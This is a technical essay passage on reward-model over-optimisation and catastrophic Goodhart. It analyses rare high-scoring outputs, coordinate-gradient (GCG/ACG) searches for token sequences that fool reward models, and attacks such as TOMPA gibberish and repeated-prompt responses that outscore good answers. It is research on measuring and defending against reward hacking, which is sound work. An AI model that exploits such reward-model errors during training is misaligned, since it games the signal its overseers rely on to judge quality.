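All of these studies can miss rare outputs with extreme scores. An output with probability q is absent from n independent samples with probability (1 − q)^n, or about e^(−nq). For 30,000 samples and q = 1/10,000, this is e^(−3), or about 5%. If a sample of that size contains no extreme scores, it therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that such outputs occur less often than about 1 in 10,000. For the 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat, the limit is about 1 in 5,300.

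Much rarer outputs can matter to a policy trained under a KL penalty. Suppose that ordinary scores average zero and one output has a score of 1,000 and a probability of one in a million. A new policy produces it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base policy. The mean score rises by about 10, and the divergence is

0.01 · log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 · log(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats.

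That is less than half the divergence of best-of-2 on long texts. The sample of 30,000 had a 97% chance of missing the output.

The next table repeats the calculation for other probabilities. In every row, the new policy produces the output 1% of the time, so the mean rises by about 10.

| Probability under the base policy | Chance that 30,000 samples miss it | Divergence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 0.036 nats |
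| 1 in a million | 97% | 0.082 nats |
| 1 in a billion | 99.997% | 0.15 nats |
| 1 in 10²⁰ | almost 100% | 0.40 nats |

The divergence needed to exploit an output grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, so collecting more samples offers limited protection. If all 29 million responses in the larger data set were checked and none had an extreme score, the upper limit on the average frequency of such outputs across problems would be about 1 in 10 million. Exploiting an output just below that limit would take 0.105 nats, compared with 0.036 nats for a sample of 30,000, which is almost a thousand times smaller. For an output that occurs on just one problem, the relevant sample is 10,000 responses, and the limit is about 1 in 3,300.

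A single extreme output is not a heavy tail in the strict sense. The mean score in this example cannot exceed 1,000, and reaching that level would take 13.8 nats. Training would also have to find the output first. Best-of-N is affected much less, because best-of-1000 would return the output about once in 1,000 runs, adding only about 1 to the mean score.

The reward models in the larger data set have reported average scores between −7.3 and 18, so a score of 1,000 would be extraordinary. Extrapolating a smooth, light tail from the sample would make such a score practically impossible, but this assumes that reward models score the rarest outputs in the same way as ordinary ones. A language model's samples contain very few strange token sequences on which to test that assumption.

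Results from the Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B show why the assumption is doubtful. A skew-normal distribution acceptably described the model's scores for answers to mathematics problems in two thirds of cases, but Zhang and colleagues' exploiting policy produced a heavier upper tail on the same model.

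## How does coordinate-gradient search find high-scoring token sequences?

Coordinate-gradient search looks directly for high-scoring texts that a sample would miss. It starts from any token sequence and keeps replacing tokens with others that raise the reward. The basic method optimises only the reward, so it doesn't check whether the text is good or whether a language model would ever write it. Researchers developed the best-known version, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), to attack language models, but it works on any differentiable score.

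### From tokens to a gradient

Coordinate-gradient search works with real token sequences throughout and uses the gradient only to identify possible changes. An optimiser can improve an image by changing each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, but tokens are discrete and can't be adjusted slightly. Another method is to optimise the vectors that represent the tokens inside the network, then replace each vector with the nearest real token. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) warns that this replacement can lose much of the gain.

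To get a gradient, we write each token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. With five tokens in the vocabulary, the third is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). A network normally begins by looking up each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. Multiplying the one-hot vector by the matrix of embeddings gives the same result, and the multiplication also works for fractional entries such as (0, 0, 0.9, 0.1, 0). The reward therefore has a derivative with respect to every entry. Let g(i, w) be the derivative for token w at position i. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, estimated the effect of replacing token a with token b at position i as

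g(i, b) − g(i, a).

The formula was used to change characters in texts given to a classifier, but it applies equally to tokens and rewards. It takes the slope at the current sequence and assumes that the slope stays the same between the old token and the new one. A swap is a large step, so the estimate can be badly wrong.

*HotFlip* ranked changes by these estimates alone. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used them only to shortlist k tokens for a position, then ran the model on each resulting text and kept the best one. GCG also uses gradients to make a shortlist and then checks candidates by running the model.

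### A search over three positions

Suppose that the vocabulary consists of five tokens, A to E, whose embeddings are the single numbers −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the tokens in the three positions have values p, q and s, let the reward be

2p + 5q − 2q² + ps.

The search starts at CBB, where p = 1, q = 0, s = 0 and the reward is 2. The derivatives with respect to p, q and s are 2, 5 and 1, and multiplying each by a token's value gives g. For example, replacing B with E in the second position changes the reward by an estimated 5 × 3 − 5 × 0 = 15. With k = 2, the search shortlists D and E in every position.

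| Swap | New sequence | Estimated reward | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| D in position 1 | DBB | 4 | 4 |
| E in position 1 | EBB | 6 | 6 |
| D in position 2 | CDB | 12 | 4 |
| E in position 2 | CEB | 17 | −1 |
| D in position 3 | CBD | 4 | 4 |
| E in position 3 | CBE | 5 | 5 |

The estimate for CEB is 17, but its actual reward is −1 because the −2q² term outweighs the gain from 5q. The exact check rejects CEB, and the search moves to EBB. It then computes a new gradient and repeats the procedure, reaching EBE with a reward of 15 and then EDE with a reward of 17.

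The search stops there, although ECE has a reward of 18, the highest of all 125 sequences. At EDE, the gradient ranks A and B above C in the second position, so the shortlist of two omits C. With k = 3, the search would have gone straight from EBE to ECE.

### What each step costs

One forward pass computes the reward, and one backward pass computes all the derivatives. Together they give an estimated reward for every possible single-token swap, which is about 4.3 million estimates for a sequence of 133 tokens and the 32,000-token vocabulary of Starling 7B-alpha. Checking three candidates at each position then takes 399 forward passes. If a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, the whole step is equivalent to 402 forward passes. Scoring every swap exactly would take more than 10,000 times as much compute.

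GCG usually reduces computation further by testing only a random batch of the shortlisted swaps. Thompson and colleagues tested 32 changes to each text per step, drawn from the top 512 tokens for each position. Smaller batches make each step faster but more likely to miss a good swap.

Checking only a few candidates loses more when the gradient estimates are less accurate. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) tested this on the related task of finding texts that strongly activate chosen features inside the language model Gemma 2 2B. They shortlisted 1,024 tokens by gradient and recorded which swaps helped. Helpful swaps were almost equally common at all ranks of the shortlist, but the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top. Checking only the top few candidates can therefore find some of the best swaps but miss many useful ones.

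Cardoso and colleagues also found that the gradient tended to undervalue punctuation and formatting tokens. This could matter for reward models, since several of the highest-scoring short answers that Christian and colleagues found with GCG contain the asterisks used for bold text. However, the gradient may be more reliable for reward models, because some of the features Cardoso and colleagues studied respond to just one token, which makes them harder targets than a reward that varies more smoothly.

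### Changing several positions at once

Kwa and colleagues considered GCG for their search on Starling 7B-alpha but chose a faster variant, Accelerated Coordinate Gradient (ACG), from Haize Labs. ACG can change several token positions in one step, and it reduces that number as the search proceeds.

In the three-position example, changing the first and third positions to E at the same time takes the search from CBB to EBE in one step instead of two. The sum of the estimates predicts a reward of 9, but the actual reward is 15, because each derivative assumes that the other positions stay fixed and misses most of the gain from the ps term. For EEE, the predicted reward is 24 but the actual reward is 12, so exact checks are still necessary. Ebrahimi and colleagues skipped these checks when they needed many altered texts quickly for training, and applied all the top-ranked changes after a single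 backward pass. For their strongest attacks, they used a slower search that recomputed the gradient after each change.

Swapping many tokens at once works best early in the search. Suppose the effects of shortlisted swaps on the reward are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. At first, their average effect might be zero. The total effect of nine swaps then has a standard deviation of 3, so the best combination in a batch gains about three times as much as the best single swap. Later, when most positions already hold good tokens, the average effect might be −1. A single swap then has a 16% chance of raising the reward, compared with 8% for two swaps and only 0.1% for nine.

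Kwa and colleagues published these settings:

| Setting | Value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence length | 133 tokens | The size of the text, which stays fixed during the search |
| Iterations | 1,000 | The number of rounds of shortlisting and checking |
| Candidates per position, k | 3 | How many tokens the gradient shortlists for each position |
| Annealing | from 9 to 2 | Most likely, how many positions change together |

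They don't define the annealing values, but the last row gives the natural interpretation for this kind of search. The sequence length matches the longest texts they sampled from Llama 7B-chat. There are about 10^599 sequences of that length, so their figure of more than 10^2000 is too high for this search.

With k = 3, the shortlist for each position contains only about 0.01% of the vocabulary, but there are still far too many combinations to check. There are about 5 × 10^17 ways to choose nine positions and a shortlisted token for each, compared with 79,002 for two positions, so the early steps can test only a tiny sample. If the number of positions changed per step falls steadily and every step succeeds, 1,000 iterations make about 5,500 changes, an average of 41 per position. Swapping one token per iteration would average at most 7 or 8 per position.

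The search took about eight hours on one H100 GPU. A run that tested 399 candidates per iteration would need about 400,000 forward passes, which would take roughly half an hour on an H100 at 40% of its peak speed. At that rate, eight hours would allow about 15 runs.

### Local optima and restarts

The search can get stuck when an improvement requires two changes at once. Suppose a reward model scores "very good" above "not bad". Changing one word of "not bad" gives "very bad" or "not good". If both score lower than "not bad", a search that makes single swaps and accepts only improvements will stay at "not bad". *P(Yes)* (2026), which searches for the best way to fill several blanks, gives the example of two dinner guests who need to exchange seats. Moving either guest alone can make the seating plan worse. The paper compares single changes with methods that change several blanks together.

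ACG gradually reduces the number of tokens it changes at once to two, so it can still change pairs at the end of the search. But the gradient ranks each token as if the rest of the text will stay the same. "Very" ranks poorly in front of "bad", so it may never reach a shortlist of three, and the search would then never try any pair that includes it.

Thompson and colleagues found that GCG and their own extension of it often got stuck. Their extension maintains eight texts at once. Every 30 iterations, it discards all but one and starts again from that text, which usually improves the results within about ten iterations. Even so, in 60 runs that tried to maximise the activation of one neuron in the language model Pythia 12B, each from a different random starting text, the highest activation per run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

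The outcome also varies between runs from the same starting text, because GCG chooses its candidates partly at random. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from each of two starting texts. The gap between the best and worst of three runs was typically 20% of the highest activation in a large collection of ordinary text. Starting from text written by a language model gave a better result than starting from random tokens in 62% of cases. The starting text may matter less for a reward model. When Christian and colleagues used a prompt asking for the best thing ever, the search reached a score of 9.7 from a row of x's and 9.3 from a sensible sentence.

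It is therefore worth running the search many times from varied starting texts and reporting all the final scores. If one run in ten reaches the highest-scoring region, 20 independent runs have a 12% chance of missing it. The highest score found is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

The search can also loop when sequences are short. If it always moves to the best new candidate, even when the current text scores higher, it can return to a text it has already visited. Christian and colleagues found that modifications from a later version of GCG were especially important for sequences of two to five tokens. Keeping a list of visited texts would also prevent loops.

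### Tokenisation artefacts

The search produces a list of tokens, which may change when we convert it to text and back. For example, it might choose "wonder" followed by "ful", while the tokeniser, which divides text into tokens, would encode "wonderful" as a single token. The reward model would then receive a different input and might score it differently. To catch such cases, we can convert each candidate to text, tokenise it again and score the result.

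A search for possible responses should also exclude special tokens from the vocabulary. Some of the lowest-scoring sequences that Christian and colleagues found contained a marker that normally appears only at the start of a text.

A search that only swaps tokens keeps their number fixed, so it cannot find higher-scoring responses that are longer or shorter. *HotFlip* treats each insertion or deletion as a series of swaps that shifts the remaining characters along. For reward models, it is simpler to repeat the search at several lengths.

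### Searching for plausible text

Without further constraints, the search usually ends in gibberish, since most token sequences are gibberish. One of the high-scoring answers that Christian and colleagues found begins "Ultimate answer & undervalued: ** authentic Love.**" To find more plausible responses, we can add a fluency term to the objective. In the form that Thompson and colleagues use, the search maximises

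U(y) + (λ/n) · log p(y),

where p(y) is the probability that a language model gives to the whole text y, n is its number of tokens, and λ sets the weight on fluency.

For reward models, the natural choice for p is the base policy π₀. A policy that always returns y has a KL divergence of −log π₀(y) from π₀. If λ = βn, the search maximises the usual training objective, E[U] − β·KL, over policies that always return the same response. The fluency term then measures how far a policy would have to move from π₀ to exploit y.

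Small gains in score can require a large loss of fluency. In one experiment, Thompson and colleagues searched for 12-token texts after which Pythia 12B would predict the word "dog". As the gap between the model's internal score for "dog" and its score for the next most likely token rose from 3.2 to 4.6, the text's perplexity (the inverse of the typical probability per token) rose from 208 to 18,840. The less fluent text was about e^54 times less probable as a whole.

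A search can use the gradient of the fluency term only if the reward model and the language model share a tokeniser. Tokenisers can differ substantially, and in one test in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026), the mismatch between the language model's tokeniser and those of the reward models was 45% or 55%. A search can avoid this requirement by shortlisting with the reward gradient alone and adding the fluency term only in the exact check, where each model can use its own tokeniser.

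Cardoso and colleagues found no sign that adding a fluency term helps GCG avoid poor local optima. They tested four weights, and larger weights led to lower activations. Their own method, ADAPT, starts with a search that needs no gradient, introduces the fluency penalty gradually, and takes about half of its token changes from the language model's predictions instead of the gradient. ADAPT beat GCG on 70% of 486 features, but this comparison doesn't separate the effects of the three differences.

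A language model can also write the text, with the reward gradient only influencing its choices. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) builds on methods that use one-hot gradients to shift next-token probabilities. In *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance*, which applies reward gradients to language models that fill in a text gradually, all the gradient-based methods outperformed best-of-N on three benchmarks. Such methods explore a much smaller set of texts than GCG, but a policy is more likely to produce the texts they find.

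## What does a high score found by search say about the tail?

A single text gives a lower bound on the tail function. If the base policy writes a text with probability q and the text scores s, then F̄(x) is at least q for every x below s. Finding more texts raises the bound, because their probabilities add up. An incomplete search can't give an upper bound, because the texts it didn't visit may score higher, so it can reveal a heavy tail but can't rule one out.

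Suppose that sampled scores look standard normal, but a search then finds a text with probability one in a billion that scores 50. Under the normal distribution, the chance of a score above 50 is about 10^−545, so the normal describes the tail badly. An exponential with rate 1 also fails, because the chance is only 2 × 10^−22. With rate 0.4, the chance is 2 × 10^−9, which is compatible with the search result, and the distribution is still light-tailed.

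One text can therefore rule out a particular fit, but it can't rule out every light tail. The useful quantity is (−log q)/s, the text's improbability in nats per point of score, which is 0.41 in this example. Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues relies on the corresponding ratio for the whole tail, (−log F̄(t))/t, falling toward zero as t grows. To make a good case for a heavy tail, a search would need to find a series of texts whose ratios fall as their scores rise, such as one that scores 500 at 35 nats (0.07) and one that scores 5,000 at 50 nats (0.01).

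For long texts, finding a single high-scoring text gives only a very loose lower bound on the tail function. If a language model's ordinary text has a surprisal of about 1 nat per token, a typical response of 133 tokens has a probability of about 10^−58. Suppose one such response scores at the 99th percentile. The tail function at that score is 0.01, but finding the response shows only that it is at least 10^−58, because almost all of the tail's probability belongs to other texts.

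### The best sequence found on Starling

The highest-scoring sequence that Kwa and colleagues found for Starling 7B-alpha, using accelerated coordinate gradient, scored 2.2377. Its log-probability was −1339.70 under Llama 2-chat, apparently the model that they elsewhere call Llama 7B-chat. They considered a policy that produces this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the chat model. With α = 0.01, the divergence is approximately

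α · (log α − log q) = 0.01 × (−4.61 + 1339.70) = 13.35 nats.

The paper has a minus sign in front of 1339.70, which would make the divergence −13.44. That is impossible, but the stated result of 13.35 is correct. The calculation of the gain has a similar misprint, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.02571, where the left side actually equals 0.01905. The stated 0.02571 is right if the chat model's average score is −0.3329, which makes the difference 2.2377 + 0.3329 = 2.5706.

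So the gain is only about 0.026, which is very small for a divergence of 13.35 nats. Best-of-N has the same divergence when N is about 1.7 million, since log N − (N − 1)/N is then 13.35. If the scores are normally distributed, best-of-1.7 million raises the average by about five standard deviations, which would be less than 0.026 only if the standard deviation were below about 0.005.

The sequence is so improbable because it is close to random. Its negative log-probability averages 1339.70/133, or about 10.1 nats per token, compared with 10.4 for a token drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 32,000.

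The search result proves only that the chat model exceeds a score of 2.23 with a probability of at least 10^−582, which is true of any reasonable distribution. If the standard deviation of the scores were 1, a normal distribution would put the chance at about 0.5%. Eight hours of search found nothing higher, which is some evidence for a light tail, because the search would probably have found huge scores if the reward model gave them to many kinds of gibberish. Kwa and colleagues don't treat this as conclusive, and acknowledge that they could not search the whole space and that better optimisation might still find heavy-tailed rewards in open models.

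### How high would a score have to be?

A policy that outputs a text found by search with probability α raises its average score by α times the text's lead over the previous average. If the text is very improbable under the reference model, the policy's KL divergence from that model is about α times the text's negative log-probability in nats. The gain per nat is therefore roughly the lead divided by the negative log-probability. For the Starling sequence, this is 2.57/1340, or about 0.002 points per nat.

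The table shows how large a lead a 133-token text would need for a policy to gain 1 point with a KL divergence of 1 nat.

| Average cost per token | Cost of the whole text | Lead needed for a gain of 1 at 1 nat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 13 nats | 10 |
| 1 nat | 133 nats | 127 |
| 5 nats | 665 nats | 658 |
| 10.1 nats | 1,340 nats | about 1,330 |

A text with the same probability as the Starling sequence would have to score about 1,330. Even a fluent text at 1 nat per token would need a lead of 127, far more than any of the searches described below achieved.

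These figures assume that the policy must reproduce one exact text, so they overstate the KL divergence needed to exploit an error. If only 20 of the 133 tokens in the Starling sequence affected its score, the policy could write anything in the other positions. Together, all such texts would have a log probability of about −200 nats, and producing one of them 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 2 nats instead of 13.35. Researchers could check which tokens matter by replacing them one at a time with samples from the language model and seeing which replacements lower the score.

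The correction wouldn't change the conclusion in this case. The gain would still be 0.026, while best-of-18, which also has a KL divergence of about 2 nats, raises the average of a normal distribution by 1.8 standard deviations. The sequence is harmless mainly because its score is low. A policy would have to produce it 39% of the time to raise the average by 1 point.

### From found texts to probabilities

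A lower bound becomes an estimate if we can account for all the high-scoring texts and not just one. Importance sampling does this by drawing texts from a second distribution g, under which high scores are common, and then correcting for the change:

F̄(x) = E[(π₀(y)/g(y)) · 1(U(y) > x)], with y drawn from g.

The indicator 1(U(y) > x) is 1 if the text scores above x and 0 otherwise. Suppose that high-scoring texts have a total probability of one in a million under the base policy but appear half the time under g, in the same proportions to one another. Each high-scoring draw then counts for 0.000001/0.5, or two in a million, and the average over all draws is one in a million. A hundred draws from g give a standard error of 10% of the true value. Sampling from the base policy would take 100 million draws for the same accuracy.

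In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used this method to estimate how often a small language model predicts a given token when its input is random. They tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random input. The target tokens had true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they established with about 4.3 billion samples. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

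One of their methods turns greedy coordinate gradient into a sampler. At each step it picks a random position and computes the gradient there. It then draws a replacement token, favouring tokens that the gradient recommends and that are likely under the original input distribution. A standard accept-or-reject rule ensures that, in the long run, the sampler visits each input x in proportion to

p(x) · e^(s(x)/T),

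where p is the original distribution, s is the model's internal score for the target token, and T is a temperature. A plain search would head for the highest score and stay there. This version also spends time on inputs that are somewhat less extreme but much more probable.

The optimal policy under a KL penalty has the same form, with β = T, so a language model trained against a reward model could be used as g. Both π₀(y) and g(y) are easy to compute because each model assigns a probability to every token of y.

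The main practical difficulty would be that the weights π₀(y)/g(y) can vary enormously for long texts. If their logarithms are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, then 10,000 draws give only about as much information as one independent draw. A policy close to the base policy gives steadier weights but fewer high scores, so it makes sense to start there and use a series of policies with progressively weaker penalties.

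Importance sampling can also miss high-scoring texts, as search can. If g almost never produces one family of them, the estimate will almost always leave that family out. Wu and Hilton illustrate the difference between finding an input and estimating a probability with the hash function SHA-256, which turns any input into a number that looks random. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

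They therefore also tested methods that don't need to find an example. The better of these splits each of n internal states of the model into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part as if the two were independent. This gives n² artificial states, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536 real ones. The method did better than naive sampling but worse than both of their importance-sampling methods.

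Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the same problem in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They report that importance sampling often finds no examples for the rarest tokens and so gives an estimate of zero. The recombination method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, because uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

Their alternative, multilevel splitting, breaks one very rare event into a series of moderately rare ones:

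1. Draw a population of samples and set a level that, say, a tenth of them exceed.
2. Discard the samples below the level and replace them with copies of the survivors.
3. Change the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes a copy below the level.
4. Set a higher level that a tenth of the new population exceeds, and repeat.

Reaching an event with a probability of one in a billion takes nine levels. In the ideal case, a population of 10,000 estimates that probability with an error of about 9%. Naive sampling would need more than 100 billion draws for the same accuracy. Parulekar and Liu apply the method to a model's internal states instead of its inputs. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, it did better than the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much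 more heavily, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

Neither paper estimates the tail of a reward model, and both deal only with single-token outputs of small models. But splitting would suit reward scores well. One could change a response by cutting it at a random point and regenerating the rest with the base policy. The levels would then trace the tail, much like the points of a quantile plot.

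A trained policy gives a simpler bound even without weights. Suppose that its divergence from the base policy is d and that half of its outputs score above m. Sorting outputs into just two groups, above and below m, cannot increase the divergence, so p = F̄(m) satisfies

½·log(½/p) + ½·log(½/(1 − p)) ≤ d, and therefore p ≥ ¼·e^(−2d).

If a policy had a median score of 30 and a divergence of 20 nats from the base policy, the base policy would have to score above 30 with a probability of at least 10^−18. If all of the policy's outputs scored above 30, the bound would rise to e^(−20), or about two in a billion. Unlike the bound from a single text, this one covers all the outputs the policy has learned to produce. Researchers would only need to report the divergence along with the score.

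### Every one-token answer

Christian and colleagues scored every token in the vocabulary, so the full distribution of scores is known for one-token responses. It was right-skewed for all ten reward models, with skewness between 0.07 and 1.76. The scales differed greatly, with average scores from −30.4 to 16.6 and variances from below 0.001 to 12.

The table compares the top scores of two of these models with what a normal or exponential distribution would give for a vocabulary of the same size. The comparison is approximate because the averages and standard deviations cover only the tokens that all ten models share.

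| Reward model | Highest score | Distance above the average | Expected if normal | Expected if exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 4.56 | 7.0 s.d. | 4.6 s.d. | 12.0 s.d. |
| GRM, Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 3.36 | 6.3 s.d. | 4.4 s.d. | 11.3 s.d. |

Both maxima are too high for a normal distribution and well below those of an exponential. But this tail comes from picking every token equally often, including code fragments and pieces of words. Few tokens are sensible answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, so a good reward model should produce a small group of high scores. The top answers were "LOVE" for the first model and "freedom" for the second. A chat model might well give either word, so they are likely enough to matter, but both are good answers rather than errors.

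To get the tail under a real base policy, one would weight each token by its probability under a language model. A single run of the language model gives all these probabilities, so the exact tail function can be computed for one-token answers. Christian and colleagues used a fine-tuned model's probabilities only as another way to rank tokens, and found that common words such as "The" and "A" dominated. They also found that more frequent English words tended to score higher. For the question about the best thing ever, this held for all ten reward models, but it remained significant for only two after they controlled for positive and negative sentiment.

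Longer answers show more clearly that an error can be both large and easy to reach. On the Gemma model, the coordinate-gradient search found a two-token answer that scored 9.0 and a three-token answer that scored 9.4, while the best single token for the same question scored 4.6. The three-token answer is an ordinary word with bold formatting and a full stop. It scored 4.9 higher than the best plain word. Taken literally, that gap means people would prefer it by more than 130 to one, which is hard to believe.

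If tokens were drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 256,000, a policy that always gave this three-token answer would have a KL divergence of 37 nats. A chat model that often uses bold type would be much more likely to produce the answer. If it did so once in a hundred responses, a policy could switch to it completely with a divergence of 4.6 nats. The Starling sequence requires almost 300 times as much divergence and has a smaller lead. However, the search did not show scores growing without limit. With about 20 tokens and a slightly different question, the best score was 9.7.

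Searching for high scores also misses responses that a reward model scores too low. On a question about the greatest thing ever, several reward models gave some of their lowest scores to words for religious and ethnic minorities and for gay people. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear mostly in rejected responses in the training data. A policy would learn to avoid these words, but the upper tail of the scores does not show this.

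They also compared the reward models with people's choices between 7,530 things and concepts on a public website. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, agreement averaged 0.29. Among the 100 items that people ranked highest, it was 0.19. Small differences between high scores are therefore not very reliable, but the drop doesn't prove that the models are worse at the top, because agreement usually falls when the range of quality is narrow.

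### Readable answers that fool large reward models

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, searched by training a language model to attack. Their attacker starts as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary chat model. It receives a high reward when the target reward model scores a response above the average for that prompt but a second reward model scores it very low. The disagreement serves as a sign that the response is bad. (For ordinary responses, disagreement told them almost nothing about quality, with a correlation of −0.05. For the attacker's responses, the correlation was −0.70.)

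An attack counted as successful if the target preferred the attacker's response to another response but a judge preferred the other response. Four people judged 50 pairs for each method, and two language models judged pairs from 128 prompts.

| Target reward model | Success by human judgement | By DeepSeek-R1 | By Llama 405B | Weakness found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% | repeating the prompt |
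| Llama 3.1 Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% | gibberish inside a long text |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% | no punctuation |

We can learn almost nothing about the tail of the score from these results, because an attack only has to beat the average score, which roughly half of all ordinary responses also do. The attacks do reveal the tail of the error. If a response deserves a score 5 points below average and receives an average one, its error X is 5 points higher than usual. Its score U is still ordinary, so the response would not stand out in a Hill plot or quantile plot of the scores.

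Bukharin and colleagues don't report how likely the responses were under the original chat model. Some could be only moderately unlikely. A language model that has started to repeat a prompt tends to continue, so the first few tokens probably account for most of the improbability of a response that repeats the prompt. Leaving out all punctuation makes a response less likely at every place where the model would normally use it, and gibberish makes a response less likely for as long as it lasts.

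Their attempt to repair the reward models gives indirect evidence on whether such errors matter. They added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary response as the preferred one and an attack as the rejected one, then trained a new reward model and attacked it again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, which by itself shows only that this particular search had stopped finding errors. But language models trained on the repaired reward models also improved for up to three times as many steps before over-optimisation set in, so ordinary training had apparently been leading models toward errors related to those the attack found.

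Another of their results, however, suggests that ordinary training may reach milder versions of these errors much more often than the extreme ones. In a test where a stronger reward model stood in for true quality, they deliberately over-optimised a policy with ordinary training, continuing for three times as long as was best. Only 1.3% of its responses to new prompts scored above average on the target while falling near the bottom of the range for quality, whereas the attacker produced such a response for every prompt.

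### Gibberish that outscores good answers

The highest scores come from TOMPA (Token Mapping Perturbation Attack), which two groups led by different researchers named Zhang have used. Yuheng Zhang's group introduced it in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026). They trained a chat model, the attacker, by reinforcement learning, but scrambled its output before scoring it. In one version, the attacker was Qwen3-8B, and they looked up its token numbers in Llama's vocabulary, which turns normal text into nonsense. In the other, the attacker was a Llama model, and they shuffled the vocabulary at random. The attacker learned which of its own sentences became high-scoring nonsense. It needed only the reward model's scores, not its gradients, and its training included no KL penalty.

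The main target was the Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. The group evaluated eight responses to each of 100 prompts, with up to 2,048 tokens per response.

| Source of responses | Average score, Llama-based Skywork | Average score, Qwen-based Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random tokens | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| GPT-5 | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| TOMPA, token numbers from another vocabulary | 33.6 | 16.9 |
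| TOMPA, shuffled vocabulary | 43.8 | 14.8 |

The Llama-based model scored all 800 responses from the shuffled version higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. Taken literally, the average lead of 26 points means the odds are about 260 billion to one that a person would prefer the nonsense. Sampling random tokens does not reveal these huge errors.

The attacker also reached these high scores gradually, through small improvements that added up. Before training, the shuffled text averaged −18. The score then climbed by 62 points, to far above what the untrained attacker typically produced.

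Zhang, Huo and colleagues don't report how probable these errors are under an ordinary chat model, which determines whether the model could exploit them. A rough calculation suggests that they are far too improbable. If each of 2,048 tokens were as improbable as a uniform draw from 128,000, a response would have a log-probability of about −24,000 nats. Producing it 1% of the time would then require a KL divergence of about 240 nats from the original model and raise the average score by 0.26 over GPT-5's level, which is even less per nat than the Starling sequence gains.

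However, the responses are very repetitive, and repeated text soon becomes easy for a language model to predict. If the first 100 tokens keep their full surprisal and the rest have only 0.1 nats each, a response's total falls to about 1,400 nats. For responses that score 26 points above average to raise the average reward by 1 point within 1 nat of KL divergence, all such responses together would need a surprisal of no more than about 31 nats, which is a probability of at least one in 18 trillion. Nobody has measured how many such responses there are, but the number would have to be enormous for their combined probability to be that high.

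When the group cut the first version's responses short, their average score stayed below GPT-5's level at every length up to 1,792 tokens, then jumped from about 7 to more than 30 at the full 2,048. A search restricted to 133 tokens, like the one on Starling, could not find these responses. Shorter attacks may still exist, since nothing pushed this attacker to make its early tokens score well on their own.

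Huiming Zhang and colleagues then ran a version of the attack with a KL penalty. They trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B against the same Llama-based reward model, with responses of up to 512 tokens, eight responses per prompt and β = 1. As the divergence grew, the target's score kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose at first and then fell. The target's scores also developed the heavier upper tail described earlier. (Penalties based on another divergence, the Rényi divergence, reduced both effects.)

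Their evidence for the heavier tail is that the average of e^(tU) over the sampled scores grew faster with t than it would for a standard normal. For a heavy-tailed distribution, the exact average is infinite for every positive t. But a finite sample always gives a finite average, and many light-tailed distributions also have larger averages than the normal. Suppose a policy has partly learned an exploit, so that 90% of its responses have standard normal scores and the other 10% use the exploit, which adds 5 points. After rescaling to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average at t = 2 is 28, compared with 7.4 for a normal distribution, although this mixture is light-tailed.

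The paper's appendix applies the same diagnostic to artificially transformed rewards and reports its most striking values at t = −0.4. A negative t gives the most weight to the lowest scores, so those values describe the lower tail, which does not contribute to catastrophic Goodhart.

The choice of base policy limits the result further. The penalty kept the attacker close to Qwen's normal text, but the reward model received that text through the wrong vocabulary, so it was scoring nonsense even before training. It also never received the prompt. In normal use, a policy would be penalized for every improbable token on its way from sensible text to nonsense, but in this experiment it started with nonsense. The result shows that a KL penalty doesn't protect a reward model when the base policy's own outputs are already nonsense to it. Measuring how heavy the tail was for this unusual base policy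 would require the divergence d at which the policy reached each score, and the bound ¼·e^(−2d) would then apply.

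## Does a light tail of scores mean harmless errors?

Tests of open reward models measure the score U, but the theory of catastrophic Goodhart is about the error X. Kwa and colleagues treat a light-tailed score as strong evidence of a light-tailed error. That inference is sound if the error is independent of the true utility V, but it can fail otherwise. If the error and V are dependent, even a light-tailed error can make optimisation harmful.

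### From the score to the error

Suppose that X and V are independent, and let m be the median of V. The score U = V + X exceeds x whenever V is at least m and X exceeds x − m. Since V is at least m with probability at least ½,

F̄_U(x) ≥ ½ · F̄_X(x − m).

Apart from a constant shift, the tail of the score U is therefore at least half as high as the tail of the error X. Neither a shift nor a factor of ½ can make a heavy tail light, so if U is light-tailed, X cannot be heavy-tailed.

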